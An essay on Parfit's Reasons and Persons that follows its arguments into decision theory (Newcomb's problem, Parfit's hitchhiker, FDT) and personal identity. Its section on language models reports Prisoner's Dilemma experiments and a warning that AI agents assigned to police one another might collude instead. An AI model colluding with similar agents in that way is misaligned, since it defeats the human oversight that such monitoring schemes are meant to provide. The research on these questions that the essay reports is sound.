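# Derek Parfit's Reasons and Persons and its use in decision theory, AI ethics and longtermism

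## The book, its four parts and the ideas its later arguments use

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is a book of moral philosophy about what people have reason to do and what makes someone the same person throughout a life. Parfit (1942–2017) wrote it as a fellow of All Souls College, Oxford. He held that most people have false beliefs about what persons are, and that they ought to change some of their beliefs about reasons once they see the truth. He described himself as a revisionist by temperament, and his targets include the idea that rationality means looking after one's own interests, and the priority that ordinary morality gives to one's own children, clients or fellow citizens.

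A reviewer in the New York Review of Books wrote in June 1984 that very few works in the subject could compare with the book in scope or cogency. The reviewer also had doubts, mainly about the part on personal identity, where Parfit seemed to neglect a person's relations with other people. In *Parfit's Ethics*, a later introduction to his thought, Richard Yetter Chappell counts him among the most influential moral philosophers of his time. Chappell also writes that population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people or different numbers of people exist, rests largely on Parfit's insights.

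The book has four parts. In Part One Parfit examines theories about how to act that defeat their own aims. He concludes that much of ordinary morality needs revision but that the self-interest theory of rationality survives. In Part Two he therefore attacks that theory again, with arguments about time. In Part Three he also argues against it from Reductionism, the view that a person's existence over time consists only in physical and mental facts. None of the arguments in Part Two depends on a view about personal identity, so a reader who rejects Part Three can still accept them. Part Four is about people who do not yet exist, and the book's last pages are about human extinction.

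### Three theories, and how a theory can defeat itself

The Self-interest Theory, or S, is a theory of rationality. According to S, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim: that his own life go, for him, as well as possible. Parfit leaves open what makes a life go well, which might be happiness, the fulfilment of desires, or a list of things that are good in themselves, such as knowledge. But he points out that all the plausible answers agree that a pain does not count for less merely because it comes later. This point is very important to the book's later arguments.

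Consequentialism, or C, is a family of moral theories whose one ultimate aim is that outcomes be as good as possible. The simplest is utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of benefits minus burdens. Other versions also treat inequality, deception or coercion as bad.

The Present-aim Theory, or P, is also a theory of rationality. On P, what someone has most reason to do depends on what they want or value now. In its simplest version, any desire can supply a reason. Parfit defends the Critical version, on which some desires are irrational and supply no reason, while there may be others that every rational person must have.

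These theories differ in whether they give everyone the same aims. Parfit calls an aim agent-neutral if everyone can have it in common, such as that children do not starve, and agent-relative if it differs from person to person, such as that my children do not starve. C has only agent-neutral aims, so a consequentialist who thinks coercion is bad should be willing to coerce one person if this prevents more coercion elsewhere, whereas most people think that each of us should simply not coerce. S is agent-relative because it gives each person the aim that their own life go well.

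Parfit argues that the self-interest theory (S) is indirectly self-defeating for some people, whose lives would go worse if they were never self-denying, that is, if they never did what they believed would be worse for them. One example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She works until she collapses, and is then depressed for a time. With a weaker desire she would avoid this, but her work would bore her, which would be worse still. Kate is better off with a disposition that sometimes makes her act against her own interests. Parfit does not count this against S, because the aim under S is a life that goes well, and a follower of S who can acquire the better disposition should do so. His other example, a stranded driver whose promise nobody can trust, later became a test case in decision theory.

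Direct self-defeat comes from the acts themselves, and the standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police question two people separately about a joint crime, and neither one's choice can affect the other's. The sentences are these:

| | Second prisoner confesses | Second prisoner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner confesses** | 10 years each | First goes free, second gets 12 years |
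| **First prisoner stays silent** | First gets 12 years, second goes free | 2 years each |

Confessing saves each prisoner two years whatever the other does. He serves ten years instead of twelve if the other confesses, and none instead of two if the other stays silent. So according to S both should confess. If they do, they serve ten years each, but if both had stayed silent they would have served only two. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person's aims under the theory will be worse achieved than if nobody had. S fits this definition, but C cannot, because it gives everyone the same aims. If a group's acts produce the best possible outcome, no member could have improved it by acting differently, so all of them have followed C.

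Parfit thinks this case does not refute S in its own terms, because S is a theory of individual rationality and each prisoner does get a shorter sentence by confessing. The argument is a stronger objection to ordinary morality. Suppose that two parents, unable to communicate, can each save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If each puts their own child first, as most people think a parent should, both children suffer the greater harm. On most accounts, morality concerns how we should all act, so this collective failure counts against ordinary morality. Parfit therefore proposes that in such cases everyone should ideally do what would better achieve the moral aims of each, which here means saving the other's child. Someone could resist this step by denying that a morality has to succeed collectively, but Parfit finds that denial implausible.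 He adds that ordinary morality is also mistaken in a separate way, because it covers only what each person does and never what people do together.

### Five mistakes in moral mathematics

True two-person dilemmas are rare, but versions with thousands of people are common. For example, each fisherman can do better by catching more, even though each does worse if they all do so. Governments can solve some of these problems with taxes or penalties. Others require people to care enough about one another to hold back, but such people often suspect that one person's restraint makes no difference. Parfit traces this doubt to several errors in reasoning about consequences.

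One error is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. A hundred miners are trapped in a shaft with the water rising, and the weight of four people on a platform would be just enough to raise the lift and save them. Five people are available, one of whom could instead save ten other people alone. An equal share of the rescue is twenty lives, which is more than ten, so by this count the fifth person should join the others, and ten people die needlessly. In a second version there are only four rescuers, all are needed, and one could save fifty lives elsewhere. An equal share is now twenty-five lives, so by this count that person should leave, and the hundred miners die.

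| | Equal share from joining | Total saved if this person joins | Total saved if this person goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five rescuers, four needed** | 20 | 100 | 110 |
| **Four rescuers, four needed** | 25 | 100 | 50 |

The right comparison is between the last two columns. Counted this way, each of the four indispensable rescuers saves a hundred lives, so these figures add up to far more than the number of miners. Parfit does not think this is a problem, because each rescuer saves the hundred with the help of the others.

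Parfit argues that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. An act that harms no one can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed, neither shooter made a difference, yet both plainly acted wrongly. To exclude bystanders, Parfit defines the group responsible as the smallest one such that the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently.

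Another error is to treat very small chances as zero. Parfit's rule for risky choices is to choose the act with the greatest expected benefit, which is the sum of its possible benefits minus its possible losses, each multiplied by the chance that the act will produce it. If going west gives a one-in-four chance of saving 100 lives and otherwise saves 20, its expected value is 25 + 15 = 40 lives, so it is better than an act certain to save 30. The same rule applies to a voter in a large American swing state who has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate would bring each of 200 million Americans an average net benefit *b*, the expected benefit of the vote is 200 million × *b* ÷ 100 million, or 2*b*. Voting is worthwhile if *b* is more than half the burden of voting.

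Parfit also imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. Suppose each reactor has many components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. To use made-up figures, a hundred reactors with a thousand such components each would run this risk a million times in ten days. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 63 per cent. Parfit concludes that people should ignore no chance, however small, when the stakes are very high or when they will run the risk very many times. The example supports the claim about repetition much better than the claim about stakes, because it is repetition that makes a catastrophe likely. A single tiny chance of an enormous effect stays tiny, and the case for giving it full weight rests on the expected-benefit rule itself.

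The remaining errors are ignoring effects on other people because they are very small, or because nobody could perceive them. In Parfit's Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each had one victim. Each torturer turned a switch on a machine a thousand times. No single turn made a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim was in severe pain. In his Harmless Torturers case, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. If imperceptible effects cannot make an act wrong, none of the torturers acts wrongly.

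A serious objection to counting such effects is that a pain is bad because of how it feels, so a change that the sufferer could not possibly notice does not seem to make it worse. Parfit answers with an argument about thirsty men and drops of water that also applies to the switches. If no unnoticeable change can make a pain worse, then the pain with no turns is at least as bad as the pain after one turn, which is at least as bad as the pain after two, and so on up to a thousand. If "at least as bad as" is also transitive (if A is at least as bad as B, and B as C, then A is at least as bad as C), the mild pain at the start is at least as bad as the severe pain at the end. That is absurd, so one of the two assumptions must be false.

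Parfit rejects the first. He says that people make small mistakes about their own experiences, and that someone can mind a pain slightly more without noticing the difference. A critic who rejects transitivity instead must still admit that the thousand acts together cause severe pain, and can call each act wrong for that reason.

This reply is stronger on what the torturers do together than on what each of them does. In one case, a torturer acting alone finds the victims already in fairly severe pain from natural causes and presses his button. Parfit is inclined to think that he acts wrongly, but knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to rest his argument on what groups do. His group principle applies only where the victims suffer most if everybody takes part. If unnoticeable changes never make pain worse, the victims would suffer just as much if one torturer stayed at home, so the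 principle would not apply. Parfit says that it needs a complicated qualification but does not pursue the point.

The everyday cases are easier because the effects are small but perceptible. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. The delays add up to more than half an hour, but no single person has much to complain about. Parfit thinks ordinary morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does great harm has identifiable victims with a grievance.

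### The attack on self-interest from two sides

Part One does not refute S. Parfit begins his new attack with someone who chooses a painful death to save several other people. He knows the facts and is thinking clearly. If he had refused, he would not have been haunted by remorse, and the rest of his life would have been well worth living. According to S, his choice is irrational. Parfit replies that the desire to help others, when helping is admirable or a duty, is no less rational than the bias in one's own favour, and he thinks the same of the desire to create a masterpiece or make a fundamental discovery. He admits that this is not decisive, since a defender of S can insist that self-interest is supremely rational. Chappell finds it hard to see any fair, non-dogmatic basis for insisting on that.

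The defender can also argue from time. I shall have reasons tomorrow to pursue tomorrow's aims, so I have those reasons today, and P must be wrong to look only at present aims. But if reasons reach across time, why do they not reach across persons? S occupies a middle position:

| | Requires equal weight for everyone's interests | Requires equal weight for all times |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-neutral morality, such as C** | Yes | Yes |
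| **S** | No | Yes |
| **P** | No | No, though some versions require it for one's own interests |

Parfit calls the self-interest theory (S) incompletely relative because it gives special weight to the agent's own interests but not to the agent's present aims. A moralist can ask its defenders why they disregard other people's interests, and a believer in the present-aim theory (P) can ask why they should now care about aims they do not have now. A good answer to one critic tends to support the other. Take Proximus, an imaginary man who cares more about the near future and puts off pains even when the delay makes them worse. The best criticism of him is that a pain hurts no less because it comes later. The same is true of a pain that someone else feels, so the argument is equally good against S.

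The defender can reply that every later time will one day be "now" for Proximus, while other people will never be him. Parfit grants that this has some force, but he denies that refuting Proximus establishes S, since the Critical version of P can also require equal concern for all the parts of one's own life, provided that this concern need not outrank every other. This fallback argument is more persuasive than the comparison between "I" and "now", which he says holds only at a formal level.

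It does depend on the claim that desires can be irrational, which Parfit supports by imagining a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs about time, calendars or himself. Parfit says this is irrational because the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. Chappell reports that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject the self-interest theory as a result of such arguments.

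### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

Believers in S who demand equal concern for all times must apply that demand to the past too. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he has come for a completely safe but very painful operation. The surgeon cannot use anaesthetics because he needs the patient's co-operation. Afterwards the staff give each patient a drug that removes the memory of the last few hours, so Parfit cannot tell whether he has had his operation. The nurse knows he is one of two patients, but not which one. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today.

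He hopes for the ten hours, and he expects most people would too. He includes the amnesia to keep the comparison fair, since nobody has memories of a future pain. In a second version, he remembers suffering but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours yesterday and it is over, or he suffered for two hours and has one more to come. He still prefers the first, even though it means five hours of pain in his life instead of three, because none of it lies ahead.

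One explanation is that we care less about the past because we cannot affect it. But prisoners who know they will be tortured later today cannot affect that either, and they do not treat it as if it were already over.

Parfit thinks a defender of S has two positions worth taking on this bias towards the future. The first is that the mere timing of a pain never matters, so it is irrational to feel relieved that an ordeal is over, which is hard to believe. The second is that time really passes and past suffering does not matter at all. Parfit tests this second position with an exile who hears that his mother faces months of agony before she dies, and who then learns that the agony has already happened and she is dead. If past suffering does not matter, his distress should now vanish. That is just as hard to believe, because people who are indifferent to their own past pain still grieve over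 the past pain of those they love.

Parfit does not decide whether time's passage is real or declare the bias towards the future irrational. He counts the difficulty as a weakness in the self-interest theory (S). He is more definite that the bias is bad for us. Someone without it would lose the relief of having pains behind him, but he could look back on good things with as much pleasure as others take in looking forward to them, and he could forget most of the bad ones without loss. Near death, he would still have a whole life to look back on, and having nothing to look forward to would trouble him no more than having no past would trouble someone who had just begun to exist. Parfit concludes that we ought to lose the bias if we could.

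## The hitchhiker in the desert and the decision theories tested on it

The example of Kate depends on the view that happiness is what makes a life go well. For readers who reject that view, Parfit adds the case of the stranded driver, in which his own car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver is a stranger. Parfit offers him a large reward for a lift home, but can pay it only when they arrive. In this case Parfit is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always gives away a lie. He is also never self-denying, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would not pay. The stranger can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. He would have got home if he had been disposed to keep his promises even when doing so was worse for him.

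Parfit argues that the hitchhiker cannot simply decide to pay, even though that decision would get him the lift, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do.

The self-interest theory (S) is therefore indirectly self-defeating for this driver, as it is for Kate, and Parfit again denies that it fails in its own terms. S implies that being never self-denying is the most rational disposition, but it does not give anyone the further aim of being rational. Parfit likens someone who could change this disposition but does not to a patient who ignores his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and dies through no fault of the advice.

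### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Suppose the driver becomes trustworthy, gets his lift and pays. It was rational for him to become someone who pays, but Parfit denies that this makes paying rational. The philosopher David Gauthier defended an inference of this kind, most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he held that if a disposition is rational to adopt, it is rational to act on it. Parfit has two cases against the inference.

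He calls one of them Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber tells a father to open his safe within five minutes or see his children shot one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the father hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them identifying his car. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. So the father swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, because taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory but what the father does under its influence is still irrational.

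The other case, My Slavery, is closer than that of the drugged man to keeping a promise on principle. Two transparent and never self-denying people share a desert island. One turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island. The slave's best escape is to become, just as transparently, someone who ignores all threats, and to make himself believe that ignoring them is always rational. Unless the threat-fulfiller forgot this change, he would not threaten the slave again, so the small risk is worth taking.

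Then, by bad luck, the master forgets for a moment and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut the slave has just picked. The slave acts on his new belief and refuses, and they both die. Parfit says this refusal is irrational, since the slave knew that it would be disastrous for him and better for no one. He therefore rejects a principle he labels G2: if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational.

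In an endnote, Parfit considers a defence of the principle. Once the master has made his threat, the slave's belief is no longer useful, so S no longer recommends it, and the example does not count against the principle as applied to beliefs that S still recommends. Parfit replies that the same is true of promises. A belief in keeping them is useful because it makes other people willing to enter agreements. When payment is due and paying would leave the person worse off, S recommends dropping the belief. The stranded driver reaches that point when he gets home.

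None of this implies that he should cheat the stranger. Parfit denies only that the usefulness of the disposition makes it rational to keep a promise that is worse for him to keep, and says there may be other grounds for thinking it rational. An appendix on a world without deception describes a difference between trustworthiness and threats that could matter here. If everyone became trustworthy, everyone would gain, because people could make agreements that create new benefits. Ignoring threats can only save a person from losses, and carrying them out benefits one person at another's expense. Parfit finds it plausible that morality requires people to become trustworthy, but not that it requires everyone to fulfil their own threats and ignore other people's.

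### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

Parfit used the hitchhiker case to ask whether S fails on its own terms. Decision theorists now use it to ask what the traveller should do on arrival, and they compare it with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In that problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone. The contents are fixed before the player chooses to take either the opaque box alone or both boxes.

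Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that it contains $1 million, so this choice has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The player's choice can't change what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

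EDT has trouble with a case in which a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Not smoking would be evidence of not having the lesion, so EDT advises a smoker to give up a pleasure for no benefit.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a procedure, and recommends the output that would have the best results if it occurred everywhere that someone runs or predicts the procedure. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other, and a good predictor's model of a player likewise reaches the same decision as the player. A lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so under FDT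 its correlation with smoking is no reason to abstain.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. UDT is closely related to functional decision theory (FDT), and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also chooses whole policies.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Takes both boxes | Takes one | Takes one |
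| **Smoking lesion** | Smokes | Refrains | Smokes |
| **Newcomb's problem, both boxes transparent** | Takes both | Takes both | Takes one |
| **Hitchhiker, once in the city** | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| **Blackmailer who predicts the victim's response** | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

The version with two transparent boxes comes from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). The player can see the million, which is there only if the predictor expected her to see it and still leave the $1,000 behind.

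The hitchhiker problem took its present form in the same period. In Yudkowsky's 2009 version, quoted in Heighn's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is dying of thirst and the fare is $100. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading brief facial expressions, and both people are perfectly selfish. By 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares had raised the fare to $1,000, valued the traveller's life at $1,000,000, and made the driver 99 per cent accurate at detecting lies. In his own *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky says the problem has one advantage over Newcomb's problem because the driver has an ordinary motive, which is to collect the fare without going to court.

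### Why some travellers pay

Once a traveller who follows CDT reaches the city, he won't pay, because paying would cost him $1,000 and nothing he does there can put him back in the desert. A traveller who follows EDT won't pay either, because he already knows that he is safe and paying would bring no further good news. Both can foresee this while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them to die.

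An FDT traveller asks what would follow if his procedure for this situation had the output "refuse". The driver's judgement depends on that output, because she reads the traveller's face and the traveller can predict what he will do. As Heighn explains it, the person in the desert is already running a model of his later self. So the FDT traveller compares two kinds of people. If the driver is equally likely to misread either kind, their losses are these:

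| | Driver reads him correctly (99%) | Driver misreads him (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would pay** | Rescued, loses $1,000 | Left to die, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| **Would refuse** | Left to die, loses $1,000,000 | Rescued, loses nothing | $990,000 |

Payers still do better on average with a much less accurate driver. If she is right with probability *q*, payers lose 1,000*q* + 1,000,000(1 − *q*) on average and refusers lose 1,000,000*q*. These losses are equal when *q* is about 50.03 per cent, so payers lose less if the driver is more accurate than that, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

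The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In both, a person receives a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if the driver or predictor expects him to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing misleads them, since the hitchhiker's story includes a vivid threat of death and a debt to his rescuer.

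Researchers disagree about which feature of FDT explains these choices. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note that CDT and EDT calculate expected utility given what the agent has observed, while FDT calculates the expected utility of adopting a decision rule, without taking the observation as given. They argue that this updatelessness explains why FDT recommends taking one box when both are transparent, and that an updateless version of CDT would recommend the same. Yudkowsky thinks updatelessness is not needed in the desert. He says an agent using his earlier timeless decision theory also pays, because it reasons that if its procedure had output "refuse" it would have died. If MacDermott and colleagues are right, someone can accept the case for paying without accepting FDT's claim that decisions have logical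 as well as physical effects.

### Whether paying is rational or only useful to be disposed to do

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from precommitment. Followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves in advance to pay, since doing so would be worth up to $979,010 to them on the figures above. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if it is rational to bind oneself, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one had.

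This is very close to the inference that Parfit rejected. Signing a binding contract in the desert has good effects, and so does swallowing the drug during the robbery, but it does not follow that the later behaviour is rational when there is no contract and the benefit has already arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas a follower of CDT who expects such problems would choose to stop following CDT. Parfit had already considered theories that imply people should stop believing them, which he calls self-effacing. He argues that such a theory might still be the best one, and he sees no reason to assume that the truth about rationality is also good for us to believe.

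Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the argument that FDT agents end up with more of what they want. They concede that anyone can invent a problem that punishes followers of a particular theory, such as one with a mind reader who pays only followers of EDT. So they limit the claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness.

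Wolfgang Schwarz pressed this point in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would still rather live miserably than never have existed. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT advises him to have them. A man in his position who follows CDT stays childless and has a better life. A defender of FDT can answer that the comparison is uneven, because the CDT follower should also have a father who followed CDT, in which case he would probably never have been born. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the notion of fairness that still lacks a definition.

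William MacAskill's example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) is harder to dismiss. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take the right-hand box. FDT recommends the left-hand box. The defence is that people disposed to take it almost never find a bomb there. Even if the agent values her life at a trillion dollars, this policy costs her a trillionth of a dollar on average, while taking the right-hand box always costs $100. But she can already see the bomb, so taking the left-hand box would almost certainly kill her, and nobody else would benefit from her death.

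Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar conclusion. In their blackmail case, the blackmailer starts a program that will release a secret, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse. Refusers then lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing, even to a victim who has received the blackmail letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate rises above 0.1 per cent, FDT recommends paying.

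That victim is in nearly the same position as Parfit's slave with the coconut. Parfit thinks refusing is plainly irrational, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a rational agent refuses, so neither side can use the example to convince the other. They disagree about whether to judge an act by its results in the situation the agent knows she is in, or by the results of her whole policy across the situations she might have been in. The argument from utility supports FDT only if the policy is the right thing to judge. A follower of CDT can accept every figure in the hitchhiker table and say that it shows which kind of person it is better to be.

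FDT looks more attractive in the hitchhiker case than in the bomb case, although the reasoning is the same. But the traveller gives up only $1,000, and he made a promise to someone who saved his life, which may be one of the other grounds Parfit had in mind. So the common feeling that he should pay is weaker evidence for FDT than it first appears.

FDT is also less complete than its rivals. To apply it, an agent needs to know what else would be different if a mathematical function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody yet has a satisfactory method for working this out. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes decision theorists more broadly for tending to treat even causal diagrams as heuristics rather than formal mathematical objects.

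Neal (2026), who defends CDT, thinks that it often gives the answer its critics want. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* distinguishes two ways of predicting a choice. A predictor could be fairly accurate by using statistical patterns in people's histories, and Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes in that case. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the player cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. CDT then recommends taking one box, because the simulated player's choice determines what goes into the box.

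The same reasoning would apply to a driver who simulated the traveller's arrival in the city. A traveller who seemed to be in the city might be the simulation, in which case paying would cause the driver to rescue the real traveller. This reasoning does not help if the driver instead detects lies from blushes, so followers of CDT still die in the desert in Parfit's version of the case.

### Tests on language models

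These puzzles matter in practice for AI systems. MacDermott and colleagues note that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code, so it may often meet exact copies of itself or accurate predictors of its behavior. They also warn that when safety proposals use several AI agents to police one another, agents that cooperate with similar agents might collude instead.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the structure of Newcomb's problem when the players reason alike. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. When they did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0 per cent and reached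 full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

Of the other three models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, though its cooperation rose slowly. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of samples at a score of 80 per cent, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. This drop is hard to reconcile with any of the decision theories, since a stronger correlation should never make cooperation less attractive.

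The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. Another model judged that maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration throughout. Arguments that similar reasoners will make the same choice became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases. But some of the behaviour seems to have little to do with real similarity. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise.

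Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to have more favourable attitudes towards EDT. They credit Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) with first finding this trend.

Cooperation with a similar player cannot show whether a model reasons in line with EDT or FDT, because both theories recommend it. The hitchhiker case would distinguish the two theories, because only FDT recommends paying after the rescue. No published study appears to have tested language models on that case.

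## What matters in survival when a person or an AI system is copied

Functional decision theory treats all the copies of a decision procedure as making one decision. It leaves open whether copies of a person would be one person, and how someone should feel about being replaced by a copy. Part Three of *Reasons and Persons* is about these questions.

Parfit first distinguishes two senses of "the same". Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, without being numerically identical, or one and the same ball. If someone paints a white ball red, its appearance changes, but it is still numerically the same ball. People who wonder whether they will be alive next year are asking about numerical identity.

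Reductionists believe that a person's existence over time consists only in other facts, such as the survival of a brain and the links between earlier and later thoughts. We can state these facts without saying whose thoughts they are. Most people already think of nations this way, believing that France's existence consists only in its citizens living together on its territory. Non-Reductionists think that a person is something more, such as a soul, or that identity is a further fact beyond the physical and mental ones.

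A Reductionist can accept that some questions about identity have no answer. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later a few members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the same club? If the old rules did not cover this case, there may be no answer, yet someone who knows what the members did is not missing any information. Parfit calls such a question empty. Most people find it very hard to believe that "Am I about to die?" could ever be an empty question.

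### Connectedness, continuity and Relation R

Parfit builds on John Locke's view that remembering an earlier person's experiences makes someone that same person. Locke's view needs revising because people forget things they have done, so Parfit includes other mental links and lets them form chains. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. It is strong when at least half as many direct links hold over a day as hold over each day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

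A psychological account of identity has to use continuity, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. A woman of sixty has thousands of links to herself yesterday, and yesterday she had as many to the day before, but she has very few direct links to herself as a child. Parfit nevertheless thinks connectedness is more important than continuity. He uses "Relation R" to mean connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and he argues that any cause will do. Identity also requires that nobody else stand in this relation to the earlier person.

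Joseph Butler argued against Locke that memory presupposes identity, because people can remember only their own experiences. Parfit answers with quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. She then seems to remember lightning striking a bell-tower in Venice, where she has never been. Jane can know how the lightning looked to Paul without believing that she saw it, so quasi-memory can help explain identity without assuming it.

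### Teletransportation and the Branch Line

In Parfit's best-known example, a scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body while destroying it. A machine on Mars receives the information by radio and builds an exact Replica from new matter. The Replica remembers pressing the button that started the scan and feels as if he has travelled. Some people think he has, while others think the traveller died and was replaced by someone just like him.

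In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a newer scanner leaves the traveller's body intact but damages his heart, so he will die within days while his Replica lives for another forty years. The two men can talk by video link, and if one pinches himself the other feels nothing, so they seem clearly to be different people. Parfit argues that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, even though it seems almost as bad as ordinary death, because the Replica has his memories, intentions and character.

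He later compares the case with sleeping pills that erase the memory of the last half-hour before sleep. Someone who has taken one and is still awake will not remember this moment tomorrow. Their present thoughts form a short branch that ends when they fall asleep, but few people would dread falling asleep. The comparison helps but is inexact, since the sleeper's own body wakes up in the morning.

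### From Parfit to Greta Garbo

Another of Parfit's arguments does not depend on how anyone feels about the Replica. He imagines a long series of operations, which he calls the Combined Spectrum. In the first case, the surgeons do nothing. In the next, they replace a few of his cells, so that he has an apparent memory from Greta Garbo's life and starts to enjoy acting. Each later operation goes slightly further. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and build a perfect copy of Garbo at thirty.

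The person who wakes up is Parfit in the first case but not in the last. If the question of who wakes up always has an answer, then somewhere in the series replacing a few more cells must make the difference between his living and dying. No experiment could find that point, because the people on either side of it would be almost exactly alike. Parfit concludes that the question is empty in the middle cases.

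Some philosophers think that every vague word has a precise but unknowable limit, so that a heap stops being a heap at an exact number of grains. They could accept a sharp line here too. But that line would come from the meaning of "same person", and it is hard to see why anyone should fear crossing it.

### Dividing into two people

People have survived the loss of one hemisphere of the brain. Someone would also seem to survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into the body of his identical twin. So he should survive if they moved half of it and the other half was lost. In the thought experiment My Division, Parfit is one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body, and both people who wake up have his memories and character.

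The original person cannot easily be both of the people who received half of his brain, since they could live at opposite ends of the Earth, meet years later and play tennis without recognising each other. Nothing could make him one rather than the other, because the halves are exactly similar. The remaining possibility is that he has not survived. But he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, so it is hard to see how the success of both could amount to death.

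For a Reductionist, there is no hidden truth about which of the two resulting people is the man who divides. Parfit thinks the best description is that he is neither, but that his relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival and lacks only uniqueness. The value of his relation to one patient cannot depend much on whether the operation on the other succeeds, so Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters. Division could even be better than ordinary survival, because two people would have twice as many years to carry out the man's plans.

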